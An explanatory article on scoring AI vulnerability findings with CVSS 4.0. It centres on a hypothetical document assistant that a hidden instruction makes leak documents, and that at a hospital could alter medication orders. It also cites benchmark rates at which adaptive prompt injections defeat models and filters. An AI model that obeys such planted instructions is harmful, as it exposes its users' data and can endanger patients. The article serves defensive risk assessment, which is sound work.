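# CVSS 4.0 environmental and supplemental metrics applied to AI vulnerability findings

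## CVSS 4.0 and the kinds of AI finding it is asked to score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an open standard for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities on a scale from 0 to 10. Vendors include CVSS scores in their security advisories, and companies use them to decide which flaws to fix first. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, often tie the payment to the rating (Barlow, *Beyond CVSS*, 2026). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the standard and released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the main changes as finer-grained base metrics, a new group of supplemental metrics and a different method of determining severity.

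Researchers now report weaknesses in AI products through the same channels as other software vulnerabilities, and these findings also need scores. They are hard to score because the harm from a manipulated AI product depends heavily on what its owner has connected it to. CVSS 4.0 has metrics for such circumstances, but FIRST wrote them with firewalls and servers in mind, and it is much less clear how well they fit a language model that reads other people's email.

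### The four metric groups

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the specification, divides the metrics into four groups.

The base metrics describe a flaw independently of any particular deployment. The threat group has a single metric, Exploit Maturity, which records whether attackers already use the flaw or whether working exploit code is public. An organisation uses the environmental metrics to re-score a flaw for its own deployment. Some of these are modified base metrics, which replace individual base values and carry a leading M, so MAV replaces AV. The others are the security requirements CR, IR and AR, which state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for the affected system. The six supplemental metrics (Safety, Automatable, Recovery, Value Density, Vulnerability Response Effort and Provider Urgency) are optional labels that never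 change the score.

Only the eleven base metrics are compulsory. Five describe how an attack works, and six describe the damage. The six cover three kinds of damage, each scored once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for any subsequent system, meaning another system harmed through the first.

| Base metric | Values, most severe first | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | How remote the attacker can be |
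| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low, High | Whether the attacker must get round built-in defences |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | None, Present | Whether the attack needs particular conditions in the target, such as a race to win |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None, Low, High | What access the attacker needs beforehand |
| User Interaction (UI) | None, Passive, Active | What another person must do for the attack to succeed |
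| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | High, Low, None | Secrets disclosed, data altered or service lost where the flaw is |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | High, Low, None | The same losses elsewhere |

The analyst records the metric values behind a score in a compact text called a vector string. It opens with the version number, then lists each metric and its value in a fixed order, separated by slashes. One of FIRST's examples begins `CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:H` and continues with the other seven base metrics. It describes a flaw that somebody with administrator-level access can exploit over a network, causing some loss of confidentiality and integrity. Optional metrics go at the end, and any that the analyst leaves out count as Not Defined. An organisation that keeps the affected system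 on a network closed to the internet could append `/MAV:A`, and the string would then show both the vendor's value, Network, and the organisation's value, Adjacent.

A CVSS vector string holds far more information than the score. About 15 million combinations of base, threat and environmental values share 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, so flaws with little in common can get the same score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes CVSS data to give the string along with the score. Each score also has a named rating: None for 0.0, Low for 0.1 to 3.9, Medium for 4.0 to 6.9, High for 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical for 9.0 to 10.0.

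### Who sets which values

CVSS divides scoring between a provider and a consumer. The provider, usually the vendor, publishes the base metrics and may add supplemental ones. The consumer is the organisation that runs the product, and only the consumer can set the threat and environmental values, because only the consumer has the necessary information. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of network equipment that might be used in a high-security government facility or to provide public Wi-Fi at a music festival. The vendor may not know which, so it scores a reasonable worst case. FIRST takes this to mean a plausible, high-impact scenario in line with how customers typically deploy the product, not necessarily the worst imaginable.

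Third parties that score vulnerabilities are in the same position as the vendor. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the database assesses only base metrics, though it offers a calculator for users to fill in the rest.

The provider assigns the values of supplemental metrics, and the consumer decides what, if anything, to do about them. The standard allows one organisation to treat a given value as grounds for an emergency repair and another to ignore it.

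FIRST asks publishers to label each score with the metric groups it uses. CVSS-B means base metrics only, CVSS-BE adds environmental metrics, CVSS-BT adds threat metrics to the base, and CVSS-BTE uses all three groups. The labels matter because the calculation returns a complete-looking number even when the consumer has set no threat or environmental metrics. It then uses worst-case defaults, which assume that attackers are already exploiting the flaw and that the organisation has the highest possible need for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The first assumption is usually wrong, since FIRST puts the share of catalogued vulnerabilities with known exploits at three to five per cent. The second is wrong for any system that holds nothing secret, which includes many chatbots.

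None of these scores measures risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against assessing risk from the base score alone, and says only that a well-informed CVSS-BTE score is "much closer" to risk. The specification also lists factors that lie outside CVSS, including regulatory requirements, the number of customers affected, monetary losses and damage to reputation. Threats to life are on the list too, which is odd given that the standard has a Safety metric. An organisation may weigh all of these factors when deciding what to repair, but only after scoring. The exclusions are tolerable for conventional software, since a stolen database is a breach of confidentiality whether or not it damages the company's reputation. They matter more for AI products, where the main consequence may be embarrassment or a regulator's attention, and where, as Barlow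 points out, an agent can produce harmful output while remaining technically secure.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leakage

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text as one continuous input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer gets a refund by sending a shop's support bot a message that overrides the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the model will read later. For example, a stranger hides an instruction in an email, and the assistant that summarises the inbox obeys it.

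A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user might obtain malicious code by framing the request as a scene in a play. In a post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic says that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of harmful output, and that the field has no agreed framework for rating their severity.

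Data leakage occurs when an AI product discloses information that the recipient is not authorised to see. *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a user who receives a response containing another user's personal data. NIST mentions leaks of personal details that a model memorised in training, documents that the product retrieves while answering, and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions.

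These categories overlap. NIST describes a jailbreak as one of the things a prompt injection can carry. Data leakage is a result that prompt injection can cause, but a badly configured product can also leak data with no attacker present. A scorer has to separate how the attacker got in, which belongs in the first five base metrics, from what the attacker got, which belongs in the other six. Labeling a finding "prompt injection" therefore doesn't determine its severity, since the same technique might extract a company's payroll or make a bot talk in rhyme.

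OWASP published a new edition of its ten leading risks for language model applications in August 2026, with prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second, as Coker reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams fight it hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. Excessive agency, which is giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. OWASP advises teams to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach. If that is right, much of the severity of an injection flaw depends on the surrounding system, which the model's developer sees little of.

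### One flaw in many products

CVSS already has a rule for flaws in shared components. FIRST uses the example of a library that converts images. An analyst scoring the library alone cannot know which programs will use it, so they assume a reasonable worst case, in which a program accepts untrusted images over a network and passes them to the library unchecked. Each product that contains the library then needs its own score. If a product opens only local files, its Attack Vector is Local, and if it never calls the faulty function, its score is zero.

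A language model inside many products is in much the same position, although FIRST does not discuss the case. A model that readily follows instructions hidden in documents has the same weakness wherever it runs, but who can exploit it depends on the product. Anyone with the address can plant an instruction in a product that reads incoming mail, while an outsider has no way to do so if the model sees only text written by the product's operator.

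The parallel is weaker here because a product can contain a faulty library function without ever calling it, but it can't so easily avoid relying on a model's tendency to follow instructions, which is what makes the model useful. Scores of zero because the vulnerable function is never triggered will therefore be rare. When a product is safe from a model's weakness, it will more often be because no untrusted text can reach the model or nothing of value can leave the product.

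Whether a system prompt needs to be kept secret depends on the product. NIST treats extracting the system prompt as an attack because the prompt may be relevant to security. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models and does not count their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk. A company that has written its supplier discounts into a system prompt would consider disclosure a risk.

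### The document assistant

Suppose that a vendor sells a document assistant, a language model that answers questions from whatever documents the customer lets it read. A researcher finds that an instruction hidden in one document makes the assistant disclose the contents of the others to an attacker. The vendor confirms the finding and publishes the following base vector, shown without its opening version label:

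`AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

Attack Vector is Network because the assistant itself takes in documents that arrive over a network. FIRST advises Local instead when one program downloads a malicious file and a separate, vulnerable program opens it. AC:L and AT:N mean that the attack works repeatedly, with no defence to evade and no special conditions to wait for. The attacker needs no account (PR:N), and nobody has to open the document or ask about it (UI:N), because the assistant processes new material unprompted.

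VC:H means a serious loss of confidentiality. FIRST allows High even when the attacker obtains only part of the restricted information, provided that its disclosure has a direct, serious impact. The other impact metrics are None because the attacker reads information but doesn't alter anything or shut anything down. The stolen documents could contain passwords that let the attacker do more damage. In a similar case, a web server flaw that reveals the administrator's password, FIRST tells analysts to score only the loss of confidentiality unless they know that the attacker has somewhere to use the password.

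Three customers run the product.

The first customer puts the product on a public website, where it reads only pages that anyone can open. An attacker could hide an instruction in the visitors' comments on some of those pages, but a successful attack would expose only content that is already public. The vendor's VC:H rating, which means high confidentiality impact, is therefore wrong for this customer.

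The second customer gives the assistant to its office staff and lets it read their email and files. Here VC:H is about right. The mailboxes give attackers a reason to target the assistant and also a way to reach it, because anybody can send an email. The boundary of the vulnerable system is less clear. FIRST counts two systems as one when the first exists solely to serve the second, as with a database that only a smart speaker uses. Staff mailboxes do not exist to serve the assistant, so a careful scorer might record the loss of their confidentiality under a subsequent system.

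The third is a hospital that has also connected the assistant to its ordering system, so the assistant can change patients' medication orders as well as read documents. An attacker could now use the hidden instruction to change a dose, not only to obtain information. The vendor's advisory has VI:N, which was fair for a product that only reads, but the base vector does not reflect the danger the hospital has added. FIRST permits consumers to use modified base metrics to raise a score as well as lower it, and the hospital has reason to raise this one.

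## How the environmental metrics change the score

The vendor's vector for the document assistant scores 8.7 (High). All three customers start from that score, and each can change it with the environmental metrics. CVSS 4.0 calculates the new score from a table instead of adding up points for each metric. It sorts every vector into one of 270 MacroVectors, which are sets of vectors that experts judged similar in severity. The table gives the top score for each set, and the calculation subtracts a small amount if the vector is milder than the worst in its set.

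### From metric values to a MacroVector

The first step is to choose which values to use. Under FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), any modified base metric that the customer has set replaces the vendor's value. Otherwise, the vendor's value applies.

The metrics then fall into six equivalence sets, EQ1 to EQ6. Each has two or three levels, and level 0 is the most severe.

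| Group | Metrics | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ1 | AV, PR, UI | AV:N, PR:N and UI:N | One or two of those three, and not AV:P | None of those three, or AV:P |
| EQ2 | AC, AT | AC:L and AT:N | Anything else | |
| EQ3 | VC, VI, VA | VC:H and VI:H | At least one High, but not both VC and VI | None High |
| EQ4 | SC, SI, SA | MSI or MSA set to Safety | At least one High | None High |
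| EQ5 | E (Exploit Maturity) | Attacked | Proof-of-Concept | Unreported |
| EQ6 | VC, VI, VA with CR, IR, AR | At least one High impact whose matching requirement is also High | No such match | |

EQ3 and EQ6 both depend on the impacts on the vulnerable system, so the calculation treats them as a pair. A vector with no High impact on that system cannot be at level 0 of EQ6, which leaves five possible pairs instead of six. Multiplying these 5 pairs by the 3 levels of EQ1, 2 of EQ2, 3 of EQ4 and 3 of EQ5 gives 270 MacroVectors. The six levels written in a row identify each MacroVector, from 000000, the most severe, to 212221, the least severe.

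A vendor's base vector can fall into only 36 of these sets. The other 234 require the consumer to enter at least one threat or environmental value. Without such values, EQ5 is always at level 0, EQ3 determines EQ6, and EQ4 cannot reach level 0 because only the consumer can enter the Safety value into the score.

### How experts ranked the sets

The volunteers in FIRST's CVSS special interest group who designed the scoring system could not rank 15 million vectors one by one, so they first grouped them into sets. FIRST then asked experts to compare vectors representing the different sets and judge which was more severe. The group fed the answers into Elo, the algorithm that ranks chess players from their match results, counting each comparison as a match won by the more severe set. If two sets are far apart in Elo points, an expert would very probably call the higher one more severe, while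 a small gap often means that the experts disagreed.

The group also had to set the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical, and it wanted the ratings to stay roughly comparable with those of CVSS 3. Five of its more than 30 members marked where they thought the three boundaries should fall, and FIRST used the average. A clustering algorithm then assigned the scores available within each rating so that sets with the same score have similar Elo points.

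The boundary between High and Critical thus rests on five people's opinions, which is thin evidence, although the order of the sets draws on more. The experts compared combinations of metric values rather than individual flaws, so a prompt injection gets the same score as any other flaw with the same values. If it is more or less severe in a way that no metric records, the ranking cannot reflect the difference.

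### The staff assistant's score, step by step

The office, the second customer, has not yet changed any of the vendor's values. The calculation therefore uses the base vector as published:

`AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

AV:N, PR:N and UI:N put EQ1 at level 0, and AC:L and AT:N put EQ2 at level 0. VC is High but VI is not, so EQ3 is at level 1. No subsequent system impact is High, so EQ4 is at level 2. Exploit Maturity is unset, which counts as Attacked, so EQ5 is at level 0. The confidentiality requirement is also unset, which counts as High, and together with VC:H this puts EQ6 at level 0.

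The MacroVector is 001200, which has a score of 8.8 in the lookup table. Debian's *constants4.py* contains the full table and is part of a Python calculator adapted from Red Hat's.

That score belongs to the most severe vectors in the set, and the assistant's vector is milder, so the calculation reduces the score. For each group, the most it can contribute to the reduction is the gap between that score and the score of the MacroVector one level down. The group's actual contribution is this gap multiplied by the vector's distance from the top of its set, as a fraction of the set's depth. Distance is the number of single steps between metric values, such as High to Low or Low to None.

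For the assistant, only the pair EQ3 and EQ6 contributes. The set has two top vectors, but one has VC:L, which is less severe than the assistant's VC:H, so it cannot be the starting point. The other has VC:H, VI:L and VA:H. The assistant's values are three steps below that vector, one for integrity (Low to None) and two for availability (High to Low to None).

| Group | MacroVector one level down | Its score | Gap from 8.8 | Steps from the top, out of depth | Contribution |
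|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ1 | 101200 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| EQ2 | 011200 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| EQ3 and EQ6 | 001201 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 3 of 8 | 0.3 |
| EQ4 | Does not exist | | | 3 of 4 | Left out |
| EQ5 | 001210 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 0 of 1 | 0 |

The mean of the four contributions is 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075. Subtracting it from 8.8 leaves 8.725, which rounds to 8.7.

The specification and the calculator's code differ slightly on depth. FIRST defines depth as the greatest distance between the top and bottom vectors of a set, which would be 7 for this pair of groups. The calculator divides by 8, and its other depths are also one higher than the definition implies, probably to avoid dividing by zero when a group has a depth of zero at some level. Both figures give a score of 8.7 here, but a calculator written from the specification alone could still produce small discrepancies. FIRST's online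 repository, *cvss-resources*, includes test vectors for catching them. It also lists scoring libraries by other developers, though FIRST does not guarantee their output.

EQ4 is left out of the mean because it is already at its mildest level. The calculator code by FIRST (2023) and Red Hat excludes any group with no MacroVector below it, so changes that keep the group at that level don't affect the score. If the attacker also obtained limited information from another system, the vendor could change SC:N to SC:L, and the score would still be 8.7. FIRST intended every metric change to move the score by at least 0.1, but the specification says only that this should happen "where possible".

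### What an unset metric assumes

Exploit Maturity has the largest effect of the metrics the office has left blank. Attacked means somebody has reported an attack, successful or not, or tools exist to make one easier. Proof-of-Concept means exploit code is public, but no attacks or tools of this kind are known. Unreported means none of these is known. For the staff assistant, the three values give scores of 8.7, 7.7 and 6.6.

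CVSS reserves Not Defined for cases where reliable threat intelligence is unavailable. The distinction between Unreported and Not Defined matters for prompt injection because, according to OWASP, few clean exploits reach a public database. An empty search may mean that nobody has attacked the assistant, or that the office searched where such attacks would not appear. Unreported, with its score of 6.6, is fair in the first case, but in the second the office should leave the metric at Not Defined and accept 8.7.

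The security requirements default to High, so setting one explicitly can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. If the office decided that confidentiality mattered little for the documents the assistant reads, setting CR:L would lower the score from 8.7 to 7.9.

Modified base metrics can also raise a score. In FIRST's example, a function normally requires high privileges, but an organisation grants administrative privileges by default without authenticating the user, so the analyst should change PR:H to MPR:N. Suppose the assistant had shipped with document uploads restricted to administrators. The vendor's vector would have had PR:H and scored 6.9. A customer that opened uploads to the public would set MPR:N, bringing the score back to 8.7. AI products seem especially prone to such changes, because customers often buy an assistant to connect it to another source of text.

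The 6.9 is also relevant to whether the numerical score is worth calculating. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that people often misuse or misread numerical scores. Its *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* instead assigns a rating directly from the six group levels, using SSVC, the centre's own method of making decisions about vulnerabilities. CERT/CC says that this produces the same rating as the calculator, but it cannot always do so near a boundary between ratings. The assistant's vector scores 7.1 (High) with PR:L and 6.9 (Medium) with PR:H, yet the six levels are the same in both cases.

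The objection is still partly valid, because the experts ranked the sets, while the small differences within a set come from counting steps. For an organisation deciding what to repair first, a change in a finding's level is a better guide than a move from 8.7 to 8.8.

### When every impact is None

If all six impact metrics are None after any modifications, the score is 0.0, regardless of the table or how easy the attack is. This rule applies to the first customer, whose assistant reads only public web pages. When that customer replaces VC:H with MVC:N, no impact remains, so the finding scores 0.0.

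The rule is necessary because the table has no separate MacroVector for harmless flaws. A vector with no impacts falls in the same MacroVector as one with only Low impacts. For the public assistant, that MacroVector is 002201, and nothing reduces the score within it, so without the rule an attack that achieved nothing would score 6.9.

A customer who chose MVC:L instead would get 6.9. The step from MVC:L to MVC:N therefore removes 6.9 points, whereas the step from VC:H to MVC:L removes only 1.8. Before choosing None, the customer needs to be certain that the documents contain nothing restricted. A single unpublished draft in a folder that the assistant can read would rule out None and raise the score from zero to the top of the Medium range.

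### The worked series in the Consumer Implementation Guide

FIRST published its Consumer Implementation Guide in January 2026, partly to persuade organisations that the environmental metrics are worth the effort. Its main example is a flaw in a network device that lets an attacker take complete control. The vendor's vector has the most severe value for every metric except the subsequent-system impacts, which are None. The guide adds controls one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

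| Control added | Value set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.3 |
| Firewall | MAV:A | 8.7 |
| Intrusion prevention system | MAC:H | 7.7 |
| System runs only at certain times | MAT:P | 7.7 |
| Access restricted to administrators | MPR:H | 7.3 |
| Incoming documents opened first in an isolated sandbox | MUI:A | 5.4 |
| Stored data encrypted | MVC:L | 4.6 |
| Read-only file system | MVI:L | 4.4 |
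| Redundant servers | MVA:L | 1.0 |

The fourth row changes nothing because AC and AT share a group with only two levels, and the intrusion prevention system has already moved it to the second. (From the sandbox row onwards the guide omits MAT:P from the vector, which makes no difference to the scores.)

The size of each drop depends on the other controls in place, so it does not measure a control's worth by itself. The sandbox lowers the score by 1.9 because the other controls have already removed AV:N and PR:N, so removing UI:N as well moves EQ1 to its mildest level. Applied alone to the original vector, the same change would lower the score only from 9.3 to 8.6. Redundant servers lower the score by 3.4, but only because they remove the last High impact. In the guide's example where confidentiality and integrity are still High, redundancy lowers the score only from 5.4 to 5.3.

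Threat information lowers the scores further. After the privilege control, the score is 7.3. Adding Exploit Maturity lowers it to 6.4, and FIRST presents this drop to Medium as the first meaningful one. The guide labels this row as though no exploit were known, but the vector has E:P (proof-of-concept), for which 6.4 is correct. E:U (unreported) would have given 4.4. With every control in place and no reported exploit, the flaw that allowed complete control of a device scores 0.1.

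The guide includes a maturity model for organisations. Level 0 means not using CVSS, and level 1 means relying on the vendor's base scores. An organisation adds threat information at level 2 and environmental metrics at level 3. A plus sign means that the organisation also uses supplemental metrics. Threat information comes first because much of it is free and easy to process automatically, whereas an organisation has to produce its own environmental data. FIRST cautions against treating the levels as a measure of accuracy, but the guide's conclusion says that adding more of this information makes the score more accurate for the organisation's environment. The conclusion seems closer to the truth, provided the added values are correct.

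FIRST recommends collecting environmental data through an inventory of the organisation's systems, and lists the details that bear on each metric. These include whether a system sits behind a proxy (MAV), how it assigns privileges (MPR), whether it encrypts data (MVC), and how sensitive its data is (CR, IR and AR). The list doesn't cover which documents a language model reads or which other systems it can operate. An organisation could therefore be at level 3 for its servers and still lack most of the information it needs to score the document assistant.

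### Which controls count

Because each control can lower the score, an organisation can justify skipping almost any repair by claiming controls it does not have. The guide therefore recommends validating controls before changing the environmental metrics. For the intrusion prevention system, which blocks traffic that matches the signature of a known attack, the analyst should confirm that it has a valid signature for this particular flaw, or test it by hand. FIRST also expects organisations to document changes for compliance and perhaps have management approve them. It gives no general list of which control justifies which change in value.

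Validation also means checking that a control works against the specific attack. In the guide's database example, encryption justifies MVC:L because an attacker who breaks into the database finds only encrypted data, and the keys are kept elsewhere. The staff assistant, however, has to read documents in decrypted form to answer questions about them, so encryption doesn't stop a hidden instruction from making it disclose their contents. Even if the office could show an auditor that every file is encrypted, that would not justify lowering VC:H.

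Controls on the model itself are harder to validate. The office might filter incoming email for hidden instructions, or the vendor might train the model to ignore them. An analyst can test a firewall rule by sending the traffic it should block, and the result will normally hold until somebody changes the rule. But a model may ignore an instruction in one test and follow it in the next, or its response may depend on how the instruction is worded. Even if the filter and the model together stop 99 injections out of 100, an attacker who can send email for free may send more. A new version of the model could also invalidate earlier test results.

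FIRST's guide sets no number of trials, acceptable failure rate or deadline for retesting. Before the office can lower the score because of its filter, it has to decide whether a control that works most of the time counts as validated, and whether such a control increases attack complexity as CVSS defines it.

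## Scoring how easily a prompt injection works in a given deployment

The office's filter is one of several things that could make an injection harder than the vendor assumed. A consumer can account for them by using MAV, MAC, MAT, MPR and MUI to override any of the five base metrics that describe how an attack works. The table gives the resulting scores for the staff assistant, calculated the same way as the original 8.7.

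| Fact about the deployment | Values set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As the vendor scored it | | 8.7 |
| Only people on the internal network can supply text | MAV:A | 7.1 |
| An injection filter stands in the way | MAC:H | 8.2 |
| The attack needs a particular conversation or memory state | MAT:P | 8.2 |
| Both the filter and the state | MAC:H, MAT:P | 8.2 |
| Only logged-in staff can supply text | MPR:L | 7.1 |
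| An employee must ask for a summary | MUI:P | 7.1 |
| An employee must approve the action | MUI:A | 6.9 |
| Filter, and an employee must ask | MAC:H, MUI:P | 6.0 |
| Internal network, login, and an employee must ask | MAV:A, MPR:L, MUI:P | 5.1 |

### Who can place text where the model reads it

Anybody on the internet can email the office a hidden instruction, so the Attack Vector is Network. If the assistant could read only documents written on the internal network, the office could argue for Adjacent.

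A firewall in front of the assistant's server does not have the same effect. FIRST's Consumer Implementation Guide suggests rescoring whole subnets in bulk when a firewall protects them, and the assistant could easily be on such a subnet. Outsiders can't connect to the assistant, but the mail server still delivers their text to it, so a bulk update would lower the score by 1.6 points even though the attack doesn't have to get past the firewall.

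The route by which data leaves also affects the score. FIRST tells analysts to choose Network or Adjacent whenever an attack needs a network connection to succeed, even if the attacker is local. In its example, an attacker tricks a local program into sending sensitive data to a server elsewhere, and FIRST scores this as Network. By that reasoning, a hidden instruction that sends the office's files to an outside server is still a Network attack when an employee plants it. To justify MAV:A, the office would also have to close the outgoing route.

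A Local attack vector fits a product such as a desktop assistant that reads only files employees save and open themselves. With MAV:L and MUI:P, the same malicious attachment would score 6.8, compared with 8.7 when the assistant fetches it from the mailbox.

Privileges Required depends on the attacker's account, not the victim's. The office may require staff to log in to use the assistant, but an outsider can email it without logging in, so MPR stays at None. The login would justify MPR:L for a direct injection typed into the chat window, or if the assistant read only a shared drive that only staff could write to. However, FIRST says that accounts people can create for themselves generally don't count as a privilege requirement if the attacker can obtain the privileges that way.

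*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses the CVSS 3.1 exploitability subscore, which has a maximum of about 3.9, to rate ways an attacker could reach a clinical system's prompt. Taking over a user's machine scores 3.89, misusing an ordinary account scores 2.84, and using a stolen access key in an attack that also needs some user involvement scores 2.07. The study derives these figures from conventional vulnerabilities that resemble each step. An attacker targeting an email assistant doesn't need to gain this kind of access first, because the assistant accepts text from strangers by design.

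### Whether a filter justifies MAC:H

FIRST's guide accepts both intrusion prevention systems and mitigations that "may make exploitation unreliable" as grounds for MAC:H. It also discusses protection against data loss under this metric, so filters on what the assistant reads and on what it sends out could both count.

Under the stricter definition in FIRST's specification, complexity is High only if an attacker who does nothing to overcome the defence will always fail, regardless of the number of attempts. If the filter stops nine out of ten identical copies of a hidden instruction, the tenth gets through without any attempt at evasion, so complexity is still Low on this wording. If the filter stops every copy and the attacker has to rewrite the instruction, complexity is High even if the rewriting takes five minutes, because the metric records only whether evasion is necessary.

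*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested injections against seven AI agents that operate a web browser, on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, success rose to 30.66 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23 per cent against GPT-5.5 and at least 78 per cent against the other five. Most of the successes needed adaptation, which is roughly what a High value describes. But no agent stopped every original injection, so none strictly meets the specification's condition.

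Other results also depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from its February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports the figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in its tests.

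| Model and setting | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% at 1 | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% at 1 | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | | 0% across 200 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% within 150 queries | 34% at the largest budget |

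The office can't calculate the success rates for ten or a hundred attempts from the rate for one. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 38 per cent in ten attempts and 99 per cent in a hundred. The measured rates are lower, presumably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. The setting matters at least as much, since the same model failed often with a graphical interface but never in the coding environment.

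Some newer results are much better for the defender. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's more general test, attacks succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios are representative, seeing no successful attacks is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent. Still, these results suggest that not every model gives way to a persistent attacker as readily as Opus 4.5 did.

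If the vendor moves the document assistant to a more resistant model, the vendor should rescore the flaw. FIRST allows several base vectors for one flaw and gives the example of AC:L on an old operating system and AC:H on a newer one with better built-in protection. The vendor could treat model versions the same way. MAC is for defences the office has added itself.

A defence's good result on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that it will stop attacks adapted to it. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through 2 per cent of attacks on a standard benchmark. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested it with an attack that searched for weaknesses, which succeeded 96 per cent of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight published defences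 tested.

Testing for longer is also not enough, unless the test is very long. In the 500-round attacks of *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. An office that stopped testing after 200 rounds would probably have passed them. A filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks were direct injections by an attacker who could not inspect the system's workings, so the result may not apply to instructions hidden in email.

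Progent, another control outside the model, did well too. It checks an agent's actions against a policy instead of relying on the model to notice an injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that attacks on it succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time on average, and 2.6 per cent when the researchers adapted them to the defence. They tried only one hand-written adaptation, so they call the contrast with model-based defences suggestive. In one of the three applications, attacks had not succeeded even without Progent.

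A validation test also has to deliver the injection the way an attacker would. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks but 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If the office typed attacks into the chat window, it would learn little about its exposure to attacks sent by email. The result also depends on the attack tool. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, an existing tool succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own succeeded in 6 with only 25 queries to the model.

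Blocking most attacks is not enough for a filter to justify MAC:H. The office has a reasonable case if unmodified injections fail every time in a long test over the real route, and a better one if the filter works outside the model. The filter doesn't have to be unbeatable, since FIRST doesn't require that of intrusion prevention signatures, which can also be evaded. By itself, MAC:H lowers the score only from 8.7 to 8.2, which is about as much as the evidence supports for most filters. When an employee must also ask for the summary, MAC:H lowers the score from 7.1 to 6.0 and the rating from High to Medium.

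A vector also holds only one MAC value, although the difficulty of an attack can depend on its goal. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57 per cent of the time when the goal was only to influence an answer, and 7.90 per cent when it was to change something in an application. At the hospital, altering a medication order might be much harder than corrupting a summary. If the hospital puts both consequences in one vector, it will combine the difficulty of the easier attack with the impact of the more serious result.

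### An injection that works one time in ten

Suppose there is no filter, and a hidden instruction works one time in ten because the model's responses vary. High Attack Complexity is wrong here, because the attacker has no defence to evade and the metric excludes the number of attempts. Low is not quite right either, because FIRST says an attacker can expect repeatable success at that value.

Attack Requirements covers conditions that arise from running the system and were not added for security. FIRST's main example is a race, in which the attacker must act at exactly the right moment and may have to try several times. Under the definition, such an attack may "succeed only occasionally" without further action, which describes the injection well. However, a race depends on something happening around the flaw, whereas the injection's inconsistency is part of the flaw. AT:P still seems the better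 choice because AT:N is for exploits that work in all or most instances, and this injection works in only one in ten.

Not all scorers will choose the same metric. *Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String*, a practitioner's guide, puts races and non-repeatable actions under Attack Complexity, where they belonged in CVSS 3.1. Either metric may lower the score too much. If each email independently has a 10 per cent chance of working, an attacker who sends 22 has a 90 per cent chance that at least one works.

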